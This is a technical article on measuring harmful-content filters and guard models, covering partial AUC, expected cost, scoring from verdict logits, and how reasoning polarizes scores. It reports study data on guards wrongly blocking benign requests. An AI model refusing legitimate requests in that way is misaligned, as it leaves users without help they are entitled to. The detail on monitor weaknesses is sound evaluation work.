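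These results don't establish which detector is better, because DeBERTa's TPR at 10% FPR had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points across the three runs, compared with 8 points for TF-IDF. The example still shows why an operator unsure about a bound should recalculate the ranking at a few nearby values. If the top-ranked detector changes, the choice between detectors depends on a policy decision that hasn't been made yet.

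### The alternatives

Several alternatives to the two-way area suit different situations. In the table, a and b are the ends of an FPR range, π is prevalence, and TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives.

| Measure | Formula | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| TPR at a fixed FPR | ROC(c) | The filter will run at a known cap |
| FPR at a fixed TPR | lowest u at which ROC(u) ≥ m | The filter must catch a known share of harm |
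| AUC with FPR on a logarithmic scale | ∫ₐᵇ (ROC(u) ÷ u) du ÷ ln(b ÷ a) | The cap is low, but its order of magnitude is uncertain |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | ∫₀¹ precision d(TPR) | The test set has the same prevalence as real traffic |
| F1 | 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN) | The filter gives only yes or no, and prevalence is realistic |
| Expected cost per item | cost of a miss × π × (1 − TPR) + cost of a wrongful block × (1 − π) × FPR | Costs and prevalence are known |

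**Logarithmic-scale AUC.** On an ordinary axis, FPRs from 0.1% to 1% take up only 9% of the range from 0.1% to 10%. On a logarithmic axis they take up half, so a filter's performance at very low FPRs counts for much more. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) uses logarithmic-scale AUC over FPRs from 0.1% to 10% for probes that detect requests about chemical and biological weapons. It credits the measure to *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues).

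The change of scale can greatly widen the gap between two classifiers. On two biology test sets, with Llama 3.1 as the underlying model, the new probe of He and colleagues averaged an AUC of 98.2% and an earlier design averaged 95.8%. On the logarithmic scale, the averages were 82.2% and 56.5%. Most of that gap came from the test set of biology conversations, where the new probe scored 68.3% and the earlier one 19.6%.

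The logarithmic scale works well only with many benign test items. One of the chemistry test sets has only 50 benign prompts, so a single false positive is already an FPR of 2%. The interval from 0.1% to 2% makes up 65% of the logarithmic range. If the curve is drawn in steps, nearly two-thirds of the score on that set depends on how many harmful items score above the highest-scoring benign prompt.

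**Precision-recall area.** The precision-recall curve plots precision, the share of blocks that are correct, against recall, which is another name for TPR. The usual estimate of the area under it is average precision, the mean of the precisions at each harmful item's score. In the nine-item example from the first section, these precisions are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/7, which average 0.83. Replacing each benign item with a thousand copies lowers the average to 0.50 but leaves the AUC at 0.80.

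The measure is informative when the test set resembles real traffic and misleading when it doesn't. About half the examples in many benchmarks are harmful, so a filter's precision on them will be much higher than in use. The measure also has no cap, so it includes thresholds at which the filter would block an unacceptable number of users.

Even so, it is popular for evaluating guard models. *RigorLLM* (2024) reports it with F1 on two moderation benchmarks. *TWGuard* (2026) studies a guard model for a local linguistic context and compares it with its base model using this measure, because the measure doesn't require a threshold. The study reports FPR separately, since the developers had found in deployment that false positives annoy users and raise maintenance costs.

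**F1** combines precision and TPR at one threshold. It too depends on prevalence. A filter with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.5% has an F1 of 0.94 on a test set that is half harmful, but 0.26 when 0.1% of requests are harmful. F1 also gives misses and wrongful blocks equal weight, though few operators consider them equally bad.

F1's main advantage is that it needs no scores. RigorLLM's comparison includes NeMo Guardrails, which returns only yes or no, so of the two measures only F1 could be computed for it. When scores do exist, a badly chosen threshold can give a low F1 to a classifier that ranks items well. On a standard injection benchmark, Akinrele and Gowda found that a detector combining text embeddings with hand-written rules had a macro-F1 (the average of F1 for harmful and benign items) of 0.73, against 0.64 for RoBERTa combined with such rules. But the RoBERTa version caught more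 attacks at a fixed FPR of 5%, 31% against 24%. They had chosen the F1 thresholds on validation sets with only 41 benign prompts.

### Expected cost and Hand's objection

Expected cost is the most direct measure if an operator can say how bad a miss is compared with a wrongful block. On the service with 10 million requests a day, the filter's original setting misses 1,000 harmful requests and blocks 49,950 benign ones. A stricter setting, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0.1%, misses 2,000 and blocks 9,990. The original setting has the lower expected cost if a miss is more than about 40 times as bad as a wrongful block, and the stricter setting does if the ratio is lower.

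*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses a version of this measure for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers choose each probe's threshold by minimizing a weighted sum of FPRs and miss rates on validation data, and report the same sum on test data. False positives on ordinary, unrelated traffic have the largest weight. Using this sum lets the researchers compare probes with language models that only answer yes or no, which have no ROC curve.

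The difficulty is deciding how bad each kind of error is, such as how many wrongly refused biologists are as bad as one useful answer to someone building a weapon. Areas under the ROC curve can be computed without choosing these weights explicitly, but the statistician David Hand argued in 2009 that the AUC implies weights that differ between classifiers.

To see why, let a wrongful block cost k and a miss cost 1 − k, where k is between 0 and 1. The cheapest policy is to block an item when its probability of being harmful is above k. Every threshold is therefore the best one for some value of k, provided that higher scores always mean a higher probability of harm. Now pick an item at random from the traffic, put the threshold at its score, and calculate the expected cost using the k for which that threshold is best. Averaged over all items, the result is

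average cost = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

Ranking filters by AUC is the same as ranking them by their average loss over a mix of values of k, which sets how bad a miss is compared with a wrongful block. Each filter's own scores determine that mix, so Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, call the AUC incoherent. The relative severity of these errors should depend on the people affected, not on which classifier an engineer chooses.

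Under the normal model, at a prevalence of 0.1%, an FPR of 1% is the best setting for a filter with an AUC of 0.95 if a miss is 67 times as bad as a wrongful block. For a filter with an AUC of 0.99, the same FPR is best if a miss is 106 times as bad. The AUC gives an FPR of 1% the same weight for both filters.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, averages cost over the same distribution of cost ratios for every classifier. Critics object that someone has to guess this distribution. Powers (2015), in *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation*, calls Hand's assumptions arbitrary and points to work showing that the AUC is consistent under slightly different assumptions that don't require a guess about costs. But *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019) cites a derivation of the H measure directly from a classifier's outputs, without Hand's assumed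 distribution of costs.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos also say that their objection applies when the decision about an item depends only on its own score and the threshold. If a moderation team reviews the 20,000 highest-scoring items each day, whether it reviews a given post depends on the scores of all the others, so the objection doesn't apply directly.

For a filter with a fixed threshold, the objection seems correct, and putting bounds on the area only partly answers it. The best filter in the table for the normal model has an AUC of 0.999. With a TPR floor of 80% and an FPR cap of 1%, its acceptable settings run from an FPR of 0.02% to one of 1%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the 0.02% setting is best if a miss is about 3 times as bad as a wrongful block, and the 1% setting is best if it is about 540 times as bad. An operator who knows that the true ratio is near 50 should use that ratio to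 calculate expected cost. The two-way area is more useful to an operator who can defend limits on both error rates but can't say how much worse one error is than the other.

### An area or a single point?

A filter runs at one threshold at a time. An operator with a cap of 1% will usually run close to 1%, because the filter catches the most harm there. How much it would catch at 0.2% then doesn't matter to that operator, but it still counts toward the area. Classifiers A and B from the previous section both catch all five harmful items at the cap, so they are equally good for an operator who plans to run there, even though their normalized two-way areas are 0.25 and zero.

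He and colleagues defend areas by arguing that TPR at a single FPR is too sensitive to noise. For example, with 1,000 benign test items and a target FPR of 1%, the tenth-highest benign score sets the threshold, and the true FPR at that threshold could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. For a filter with an AUC of 0.95 under the normal model, the measured TPR could then range from 37% to 57%. Akinrele and Gowda's main test sets have only 40 benign prompts each, too few to measure an FPR of 1%. TF-IDF's TPR at this nominal FPR averaged 28%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across three runs, while its AUC varied by less than 2 points.

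But that comparison is with the full AUC, which uses every benign item. An area capped at 1% depends on the same ten benign items as the single point, and the highest scores tend to vary most from one sample to another, so averaging over them may not reduce the noise much, if at all. The logarithmic-scale AUC is steadier partly because it extends to an FPR of 10% and so uses a hundred benign items. He and colleagues also found that it closely tracked TPR at 1% FPR, which suggests the choice between the two rarely changed which probe looked best.

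The better argument for using an area is that the threshold is often undecided when someone has to choose a classifier. Review capacity changes, and the FPR on live traffic drifts from its target. Someone who compared TF-IDF and DeBERTa only at 5% FPR would choose DeBERTa without learning that TF-IDF does better at 10%. It therefore makes sense to narrow down the candidates by area, then choose among them by TPR at the cap. If a contract or regulation already fixes the cap, the area adds little.

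### What published evaluations report

The clearest use of the two-way area on text is in a related task, detecting AI-generated writing. *DACTYL* (Thorat and Caines, 2025) ranks detectors by two-way area and breaks ties by one-way area, AUC and average precision, in that order. The positives are AI-generated texts and the negatives are human ones, so a false positive might be a student wrongly accused of cheating. *DACTYL* puts AUC ahead of average precision because average precision mostly penalizes human texts with very high scores, and some users care more about AI texts that are missed because their scores are low.

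They set the cap at 5%, following an earlier benchmark, and the floor at 50%. The table gives their results for five of nine existing detectors, as percentages averaged over six kinds of writing.

| Detector | Two-way area | One-way area | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 76.3 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Desklib | 66.1 | 87.7 | 91.0 | 89.6 |
| Fakespot | 61.1 | 87.4 | 94.5 | 92.2 |
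| Binoculars | 50.7 | 83.0 | 93.0 | 86.7 |
| MAGE | 3.6 | 62.2 | 78.9 | 66.2 |

Fakespot beats Desklib by more than three points on AUC but trails it by five points on two-way area. Someone who chose by AUC would get the detector that performs worse within the bounds. The one-way areas are almost equal, so most of the difference in two-way area appears only when the floor is applied.

Thorat and Caines also note that the two-way scores are much lower than the others, and take this as a sign that high-FPR regions inflate the AUC. That is partly right, but the measures also use different scales. Random scores would get 50 on AUC and on one-way area, which the software library scikit-learn reports on McClish's scale, but zero on two-way area. Comparisons within a column are therefore sound, but the size of the drop between columns means little.

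The 50% floor was a practical choice to avoid too many scores of zero and was not based on how much AI text a school or website could tolerate. Even so, Pangram was the only one of the nine detectors to score above zero on tweets. A harmful-content filter would usually need a higher floor and a lower cap, which would produce even more zeros.

A search of preprints found no paper that reports a two-way area for guard models, although a single search could have missed one. The closest is *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes a family of guard models. It reports one-way areas for low FPRs, along with TPR at FPRs of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, because real-time applications need few false positives and the full AUC can mislead. The 8-billion-parameter model consistently did better on these measures than the 2-billion-parameter model.

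Other evaluations measure filters at a single operating point. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, propose a framework for comparing jailbreak defenses. It measures the share of attacks that pass the filter and the share of benign queries it blocks. This works for every kind of filter, including those based on fixed rules, but it can't show whether two filters differ because one has a better classifier or because they use different thresholds.

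Published TPRs at a few fixed FPRs can bound the two-way area, because a ROC curve never falls as FPR increases. Between two published points, the curve must stay between their TPRs. With a TPR floor of 50% and an FPR cap of 10%, the three published points put the normalized area between 0.04 and 0.29 for TF-IDF and between 0.10 and 0.22 for DeBERTa. These ranges overlap, so TF-IDF's narrow win at that cap depends on assuming straight lines between the points. Determining which classifier has the larger area would require their scores.

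## Getting usable scores from guard models and refusals

Computing a two-way partial AUC requires a score for every item, but many guard models return only "safe" or "unsafe", and a chat model either answers or refuses. A binary output per item gives a single operating point and no ranking. Most of these systems are language models, however, and the graded quantities they compute before producing text can be turned into a score in several ways.

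### The probability of the verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. If a guard model's verdict is a single token, you can calculate a harm score from the logits ℓ of the two possible verdicts:

score = exp(ℓ_unsafe) ÷ ( exp(ℓ_unsafe) + exp(ℓ_safe) ).

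With a logit of 3 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the score is 0.88. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses this formula, after confirming that each label is a single token in every model tested. The log-odds, which is the difference between the two logits, ranks items in the same order as this score.

This method takes little compute because it needs only one pass through the model and generates no further text. It requires the logits, however, and a server may return them only for the most likely tokens. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of AI agents' long-term memory, requests the 100 most likely tokens from its verifier models. If neither verdict is among them, the study excludes the item and counts it as an error. Giving the item a middling score instead would rank it above most benign items for no good reason.

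Small choices in the calculation can change the score. *TWGuard* takes the probability p of the guard's verdict, measured over the whole vocabulary, and uses 1 − p as the harm score when the verdict is "safe". Suppose a guard gives "safe" a probability of 0.60, "unsafe" 0.10, and all other tokens 0.30. TWGuard's rule gives a harm score of 0.40, because it counts the other tokens as evidence of harm, while the formula above gives 0.14. The two rules give nearly the same score when "safe" and "unsafe" together have nearly all the probability.

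It can also be unclear which tokens count as a verdict. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which tests language models as judges of reasoning, found that a naive prefix rule counts 765 tokens in one model's vocabulary as "NO", including " November". Switching to exact matching changed the AUC by at most about 0.001, but the effect could be larger on the highest-scoring benign items, which determine performance at a low FPR.

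A scale with more than two labels can give finer scores. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to grade how malicious a request is from 0 to 100, then averages the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. It also asks how benign the request is, reverses that grade, and averages the two results. Increasing the number of possible grades from 2 to 101 reduced the share of attacks that passed from 11.1% to 2.5%, and using 1,000 grades reduced it only slightly further, to 2.2%. The threshold stayed at the middle of the scale, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better ranking.

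A chat model's own refusals can be scored from the opening words of its response instead of a verdict. *GradShield* (2026), a method for preserving a model's safety training during fine-tuning, subtracts the logit of "Sure" from the logit of "I" at the start of the response. Refusals often begin with "I" and harmful answers with "Sure", so a higher score suggests that the model will refuse. But helpful answers can also begin with "I", and *GradShield* uses the score as a training signal, not to rank benign requests at a low FPR.

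### Stated confidence and repeated sampling

If the logits are unavailable, you can ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100, which takes only a few extra tokens. The number is usually the model's confidence in its verdict, so "safe" with a confidence of 92 becomes a harm score of 8.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple, 2025) compares this method with verdict probabilities for QwQ-32B, a model that normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR, averaged over nine safety test sets.

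| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

On three of the nine test sets, stated confidence caught no harmful items at this FPR, with or without reasoning. Yet the two scores ranked items similarly overall, with average rank correlations above 0.8. Chegini and colleagues attribute the failure to stated confidence having too few distinct values to adjust the threshold finely.

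The wording of the prompt also affects detection. The study's main experiment did not ask for a confidence, and QwQ-32B's verdict probabilities with reasoning caught only 8.1% of harm at 1% FPR, about half as much as in the table. An evaluation should therefore use the same prompt as the deployed filter.

Another option is to run the model several times and use the share of runs that end in "unsafe" or in a refusal as the score. If a guard gives its verdict immediately, this estimate of the verdict probability is noisy and takes extra compute. Five runs allow only six different scores, and most items may score 0 or 1. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) reran each item five times on GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard model for text and images that reasons before its verdict. Two runs on the same text disagreed only 2.5% of the time.

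Given that figure, at most about 6% of texts would get a score other than 0 or 1 from five runs. If a guard calls an item unsafe with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the probability that five runs are not unanimous is at most 2.5 times that. Each run took about 10 seconds, so five runs in sequence would take about 50 seconds per item.

For guards that reveal only their verdicts, *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate the probability q that a verdict is correct. You could use q as the harm score for an "unsafe" verdict and 1 − q for a "safe" one. The resulting curve would describe the guard and the extra model together, not the guard alone.

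### Probes and classifier heads

A probe gives a graded score directly from activations that the main model has already calculated, so it adds little computation. The operator needs access to those activations, as well as labeled examples to train the probe. *PGuard* produces a risk probability for every token as the model writes. If a filter stops a response as soon as any token's probability crosses a single threshold, the response's score is its highest token probability.

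Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, train one probe for each layer of a model, keep those that do well on validation data, and take a majority vote. Averaging the probes' probabilities would give a finer score, because the vote discards how confident each probe is. The probes predict whether the model's response will be harmful, so a dangerous request that the model would refuse counts as benign. Their FPR is therefore not comparable with that of a guard that judges requests.

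A classifier head is a small final layer that converts a model's internal summary of the text into a probability. Na's ResponseGuard uses one:

score = σ(g(h)).

Here h is the summary of the request, the response and any image, g is the head, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. Na measured 68 milliseconds per verdict, which is about 150 times faster than the reasoning guard. ResponseGuard did slightly better on harmful responses, with an F1 of 77.3 against 76.6, and worse on harmful prompts, with 75.9 against 78.7.

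The main drawback of a classifier head is the training it requires. ResponseGuard was trained on about 123,000 labeled examples, and a policy change generally means collecting new labels and retraining, whereas a guard that takes its policy from the prompt needs only a new prompt.

### How reasoning can damage the ranking

The main experiment in *Reasoning's Razor* tests whether a guard model should reason before giving its verdict. For the safety tests, Chegini and colleagues used five standard models from the Llama and Qwen families, three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1), and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they fine-tuned as a safety classifier. Of the nine test sets, four contain prompts (including ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set) and five contain responses (including BeaverTails and HarmBench).

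They scored each item by supplying the beginning of the model's answer and reading the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token. In the runs with reasoning, they did this after the model had finished reasoning. The table gives the fine-tuned classifier's results, averaged over the test sets.

| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 80.6% | 76.9% |
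| AUC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 3.7% | 19.8% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| TPR at 3% FPR | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 46.0% | 62.6% |

Reasoning raised accuracy but cut the TPR at 1% FPR by almost two-thirds. With a TPR floor of 50% and an FPR cap of 5%, the averaged curve with reasoning has a two-way area of zero, because its TPR is still below 50% at 5% FPR. Without reasoning, joining the points with straight lines gives a normalized area of about 0.08.

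Reasoning also lowered the TPR at 1% FPR for all eight models without fine-tuning, by 2 to 24 percentage points. It improved accuracy less consistently, since two of the eight were less accurate with reasoning.

Reasoning moved accuracy and AUC in opposite directions for the fine-tuned classifier. On OpenAI's moderation set, for example, it raised accuracy from 67% to 81% but lowered AUC from 0.950 to 0.921. This suggests that part of the accuracy gain came from where the 0.5 threshold fell. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) trained the same small Llama model with and without reasoning and found almost no difference in average F1 (81.35 with reasoning, 81.42 without). The case for reasoning is therefore weaker than accuracy alone suggests.

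Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to polarized scores. With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned classifier's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for items it misclassified. Without reasoning, more scores were between 0.3 and 0.7. They also stopped the reasoning after each token and measured the probability of an "unsafe" verdict. For one safe prompt, this probability rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning continued.

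They found a similar rise when they averaged over all false positives, but this is weaker evidence than the comparison with and without reasoning. False positives are benign items selected for their high final scores, so their average score would tend to rise even if reasoning moved scores at random.

Polarization is a problem because misjudged benign items end up among the highest scores, mixed in with obviously harmful ones. It wouldn't matter if the order of the items stayed the same, because the ROC curve depends only on order. At a threshold of 0.5, the reasoning classifier blocked 76.9% of harmful items and 15.3% of benign ones. If the items above that threshold were in random order, lowering the FPR to 1% would lower the TPR to about 5%. The actual TPR was 13.8%, which is better than random, but the scores at the top of the scale clearly carried little information.

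### Possible remedies

As a remedy, the researchers prefer an ensemble that averages a model's scores with and without reasoning. It worked well for detecting hallucinations, which are answers that the source text doesn't support. At 1% FPR on a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of hallucinations without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning, and 79.2% with the averaged scores.

The results for safety are much less impressive. For the five standard models, the table compares TPR at 1% FPR.

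| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 3.5% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 29.5% | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 21.7% | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 30.4% | 32.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 24.1% | 36.1% | 33.0% |

The ensemble beat the version without reasoning for three models, by at most 1.3 points, and did worse for the other two. The ensemble also requires running both versions. An operator with a low FPR cap could turn reasoning off and get about the same TPR with much less computation. The researchers did not report an ensemble for the fine-tuned classifier, which had the largest gap.

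They also told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a certain percentage sure. With reasoning on, requiring 90% certainty raised QwQ-32B's TPR at 1% FPR on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%. Turning reasoning off still gave better results overall.

Na found even stronger polarization in GuardReasoner-VL-3B, the reasoning guard used as the baseline for ResponseGuard. Its scores were at zero or one 99.8% of the time, and it kept only about a tenth of its TPR at 1% FPR. The two guards have different underlying models and training methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

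Some of these extreme scores may come from rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format that Na used for all runs, any value above about 0.998 rounds to exactly 1. Storing log-odds in a more precise format would keep such items distinct. This wouldn't help if the model itself ranked the items wrongly, but it takes almost no effort to check.

### Tied scores

Ties can make a low FPR impossible to reach. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful and 1,000 benign items, and 80 of the harmful items and 50 of the benign ones get a guard score of exactly 1, while the rest get 0. A threshold between 0 and 1 blocks all 130 items that scored 1, for a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%. A filter blocks only items that score above the threshold, so a threshold of 1 or higher blocks nothing.

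An operator with an FPR cap of 1% therefore has no useful threshold. Blocking a random fifth of the 130 items would bring the expected FPR down to 1%, but the TPR would fall to 16%. For any guard, the lowest nonzero FPR that a threshold can give is the share of benign items tied at the highest benign score. If that share exceeds the cap, a threshold that respects the cap can catch only harmful items that score above every benign item, and here there are none.

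The area depends on how the software treats ties. The table uses a TPR floor of 50% and gives normalized two-way areas for two caps.

| Treatment of ties | AUC | Two-way area, cap 5% | Two-way area, cap 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly ordered | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Half credit per pair | 0.875 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Straight lines between operating points | 0.875 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Wrongly ordered | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |

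Yang and colleagues' pair count treats ties as correct, which gives 0.60 at a false-positive cap of 1%, even though the guard can't catch anything at that cap. Giving ties half credit and joining the ROC points with straight lines produce the same full AUC but different two-way areas, because much of the straight line runs below the true-positive floor. An evaluation should therefore state its rule for ties and how many distinct scores the guard produced.

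Counting ties as wrong is the safest choice for a filter with a fixed threshold, but it can be too harsh. Like classifier B in the earlier example, this guard gets a two-way area of zero at a cap of 5%, even though it reaches a TPR of 80% there.

### Systems with a single operating point

Some filters give no usable score, such as a hosted chat model that an evaluator can query only once per prompt. The evaluator can still measure one FPR and one TPR, which together place the system at a single point on the ROC plot. XSTest and OR-Bench contain benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the share of these that a system refuses is its FPR on that kind of prompt. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), for example, reports the share of XSTest's 250 safe prompts that a probe flags at a fixed threshold. The TPR comes from a separate set of harmful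 prompts.

Evaluating a guard requires both its FPR and the share of attacks it lets through. In *SelfGrader*'s tests, QGuard let no attacks through, but its FPR was nearly 100%, so it did about as well as a filter that blocks everything.

A single point gives no area without further assumptions. Joining it to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an AUC of (1 + TPR − FPR) ÷ 2, but this only restates the two rates. If the system has a hidden score, one point still bounds the two-way area, as several published points do. For a point inside the acceptable region, with floor m and cap c, the area must be between

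(TPR − m) × (c − FPR) and (1 − m) × c − FPR × (1 − TPR).

These limits are often wide. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an FPR of 9.11% and a miss rate of 9.58% for the guard model PolyGuard-8B on prompts. With a TPR floor of 80% and an FPR cap of 10%, its normalized two-way area could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.56.

*TRACE* compares 18 guard models on prompts, on the reasoning that models write before they answer, and on final responses. Its 1,993 prompts are in English and Chinese and include ten kinds of attack. Three language models labeled the items by majority vote. Wu and colleagues plot the FPR and miss rate of all 18 guards and describe which kind of error dominates for many of them. The numbers in brackets are F1 scores on prompts, in percent.

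| Main kind of error | Guard models |
|---|---|
| FPR much higher than miss rate | ShieldGemma 2B (49) and 9B (60), LlamaGuard-2 (70) |
| Miss rate much higher than FPR | LlamaGuard-1 (40), LlamaGuard-3 8B (73), LlamaGuard-4 (67), WildGuard (86), NemotronGuard (86), GPTSafeGuard (87) |
| Fairly balanced on at least one task | PolyGuard 8B (91), YuFeng-XGuard 8B (88) |
| Not described | LlamaGuard-3 1B (48), PolyGuard 0.5B (84), Octopus (83), Qwen3Guard 0.6B (85), 4B (88) and 8B (88), YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B (88) |

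YuFeng-XGuard 8B had an FPR of 15.77% and a miss rate of 13.65% on reasoning, and 14.76% and 10.60% on final responses. Even balanced guards like this one would wrongly block far too much for most services, although a different threshold might work better.

Two guards can be ranked from a single point each if one has both a lower FPR and a lower miss rate on the same test set. On a set of Taiwanese prompts, *TWGuard* reports an FPR of 0.2% and a TPR of 94.0% for its own model, against 2.6% and 56.4% for Llama Guard 3, the model it started from. A guard's TPR can't fall as its FPR rises, so at every FPR from 0.2% to 2.6% on this test set, TWGuard is better, with a TPR of at least 94.0% against at most 56.4% for Llama Guard 3. The two points don't show which is better outside that range.

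If one guard has the lower FPR and the other the lower miss rate, we can't rank them from their operating points alone. LlamaGuard-2 and LlamaGuard-4 have almost the same F1 on *TRACE*'s final responses, 63.4% and 62.9%, but LlamaGuard-2 mostly errs by blocking too much and LlamaGuard-4 by missing harm. Changing the threshold of a single model can produce the same trade-off. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe". On the Taiwanese prompts, counting that label as unsafe catches more harm but roughly triples the FPR.

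Expected cost can decide between two such points. If guard 2 has both the higher FPR and the higher TPR, it has the lower expected cost when a miss is more than

( (FPR₂ − FPR₁) × (1 − π) ) ÷ ( (TPR₂ − TPR₁) × π )

times as bad as a wrongful block, where π is prevalence. Zhang and colleagues tested SelfGrader without its question about how benign a request is. The FPR rose from 1.91% to 29.26%, while the share of attacks that passed fell from 2.51% to 1.16%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the version without that question would be preferable only if a miss were about 20,000 times as bad as a wrongful block.

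## Assembling test data and labels, before and after launch

The evaluator needs test items with correct labels. The benign ones need the most care because so few of them count toward the two-way partial AUC. With 2,000 benign items and an FPR cap of 1%, only the 20 highest-scoring ones count. Adding 10,000 requests for cake recipes would raise the partial AUC for the same filter, because the cap would then cover 120 benign items, and the 100 extra items would have lower scores than the original 20.

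### Ordinary traffic and difficult prompts

A sample of ordinary traffic shows how many legitimate users a filter would block. A set of deliberately hard benign prompts, such as XSTest or OR-Bench, shows which legitimate requests the filter confuses with harmful ones. A filter's FPR can differ greatly between the two. The *PGuard* models block a larger share of queries on XSTest and OR-Bench than in ordinary text traffic. In benign multimodal traffic, they block only 0.11% to 0.60% of queries on average.

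Difficult sets also differ from one another. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which presents the guard model LLaDA-Guard, tests guards on benign prompts that contain words typical of prompt injection. The Granite guard model blocked 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three, while LLaDA-Guard blocked none. A benchmark's author can therefore raise or lower a guard's FPR by choosing how many suspicious words to include.

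The normal model from the section on bounds illustrates the effect of mixing ordinary and difficult benign items. Suppose ordinary items have an average score of 0, difficult ones 2 and harmful ones 4, all with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold that blocks 1% of ordinary items then blocks 37% of difficult ones. The table shows the results for different mixtures, with the area calculated using a TPR floor of 80% and an FPR cap of 1%.

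| Difficult share of benign set | FPR at that threshold | TPR at 1% FPR on the mixture | Normalized two-way area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 95% | 0.53 |
| 1% | 1.4% | 94% | 0.38 |
| 5% | 2.8% | 85% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 4.6% | 76% | 0.00 |
| 50% | 19% | 48% | 0.00 |

The filter is the same in every row. If one difficult prompt in every hundred benign items can reduce the area by over a quarter, the areas of two filters tested on different mixtures are not comparable.

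Evaluators should therefore report the two sets separately. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a study of filters for encrypted prompts, reports that Llama Guard blocked 1.37% of 805 everyday prompts from AlpacaEval and 2.20% of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench. It also gives a combined FPR of 1.83%, but that figure depends on the sizes of the two benchmarks. If 1% of a service's benign traffic resembled OR-Bench and the rest resembled AlpacaEval, the FPR would be 1.38%.

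The area for a mixture of items is not the weighted average of the areas for each type. In the second row of the table, a weighted average of 0.53 for ordinary items and zero for difficult ones would give 0.52, but the correct value is 0.38. Finding the area for another mixture requires reweighting the items and recalculating.

A benign set can also be too easy because it was built using the filter under test. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), which measures how many refusals a guard actually causes, reports that one guard blocked 76% to 81% of adversarially difficult benign prompts. It contrasts this with an attack study that reported FPRs of 0.0% to 0.4% on unmodified images. That study used only images that the guard already considered safe, so the low FPR is weak evidence of how often guards block legitimate users.

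### Label errors among the top scores

Suppose 0.5% of the 2,000 benign labels are wrong, so ten of those items are actually harmful. A good filter gives harmful items high scores, so these ten may account for half of the 20 false positives the cap allows, even though blocking them is correct.

Under the normal model, for a filter with a true AUC of 0.999, this lowers the measured AUC only to 0.997 and the TPR at 1% FPR only from 98% to 96%. But the normalized two-way area, again with a TPR floor of 80% and an FPR cap of 1%, falls from 0.74 to 0.36. A better filter has fewer real false positives, so the mislabeled items take up more of those places.

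Image recognition offers direct evidence that selecting a model's failures can concentrate label errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that human relabeling found incorrect labels on 67% of the ImageNet-V2 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. This doesn't always happen. ImageNet-A, a benchmark of images chosen because a model failed on them, had about the same label error rate as ordinary ImageNet (10% against 11.1%). The two-way area makes a similar selection by keeping only a filter's hard items.

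Developers of guard models find many label errors too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) concludes that most of its guard's apparent misses are labeling errors in the benchmarks. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) attributes 19.4% of an intermediate version's 3,107 errors to mislabels. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that ambiguous or wrong labels explain a substantial share of the errors its developers inspected. For all three papers, the developers rechecked only cases where their model disagreed with the label, which can bias the result in the model's favor.

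Rechecking only the labels that a filter disagrees with can inflate its measured accuracy. A filter that blocks items at random might disagree with about 500 of 1,000 labels. If 5% of all labels are wrong, reviewers who recheck those 500 will correct about 25, and the filter's measured accuracy will rise from about 50% to 52.5%. The other 25 or so wrong labels match the filter's decisions, so nobody checks them. If reviewers corrected all 50, accuracy would stay at about 50%.

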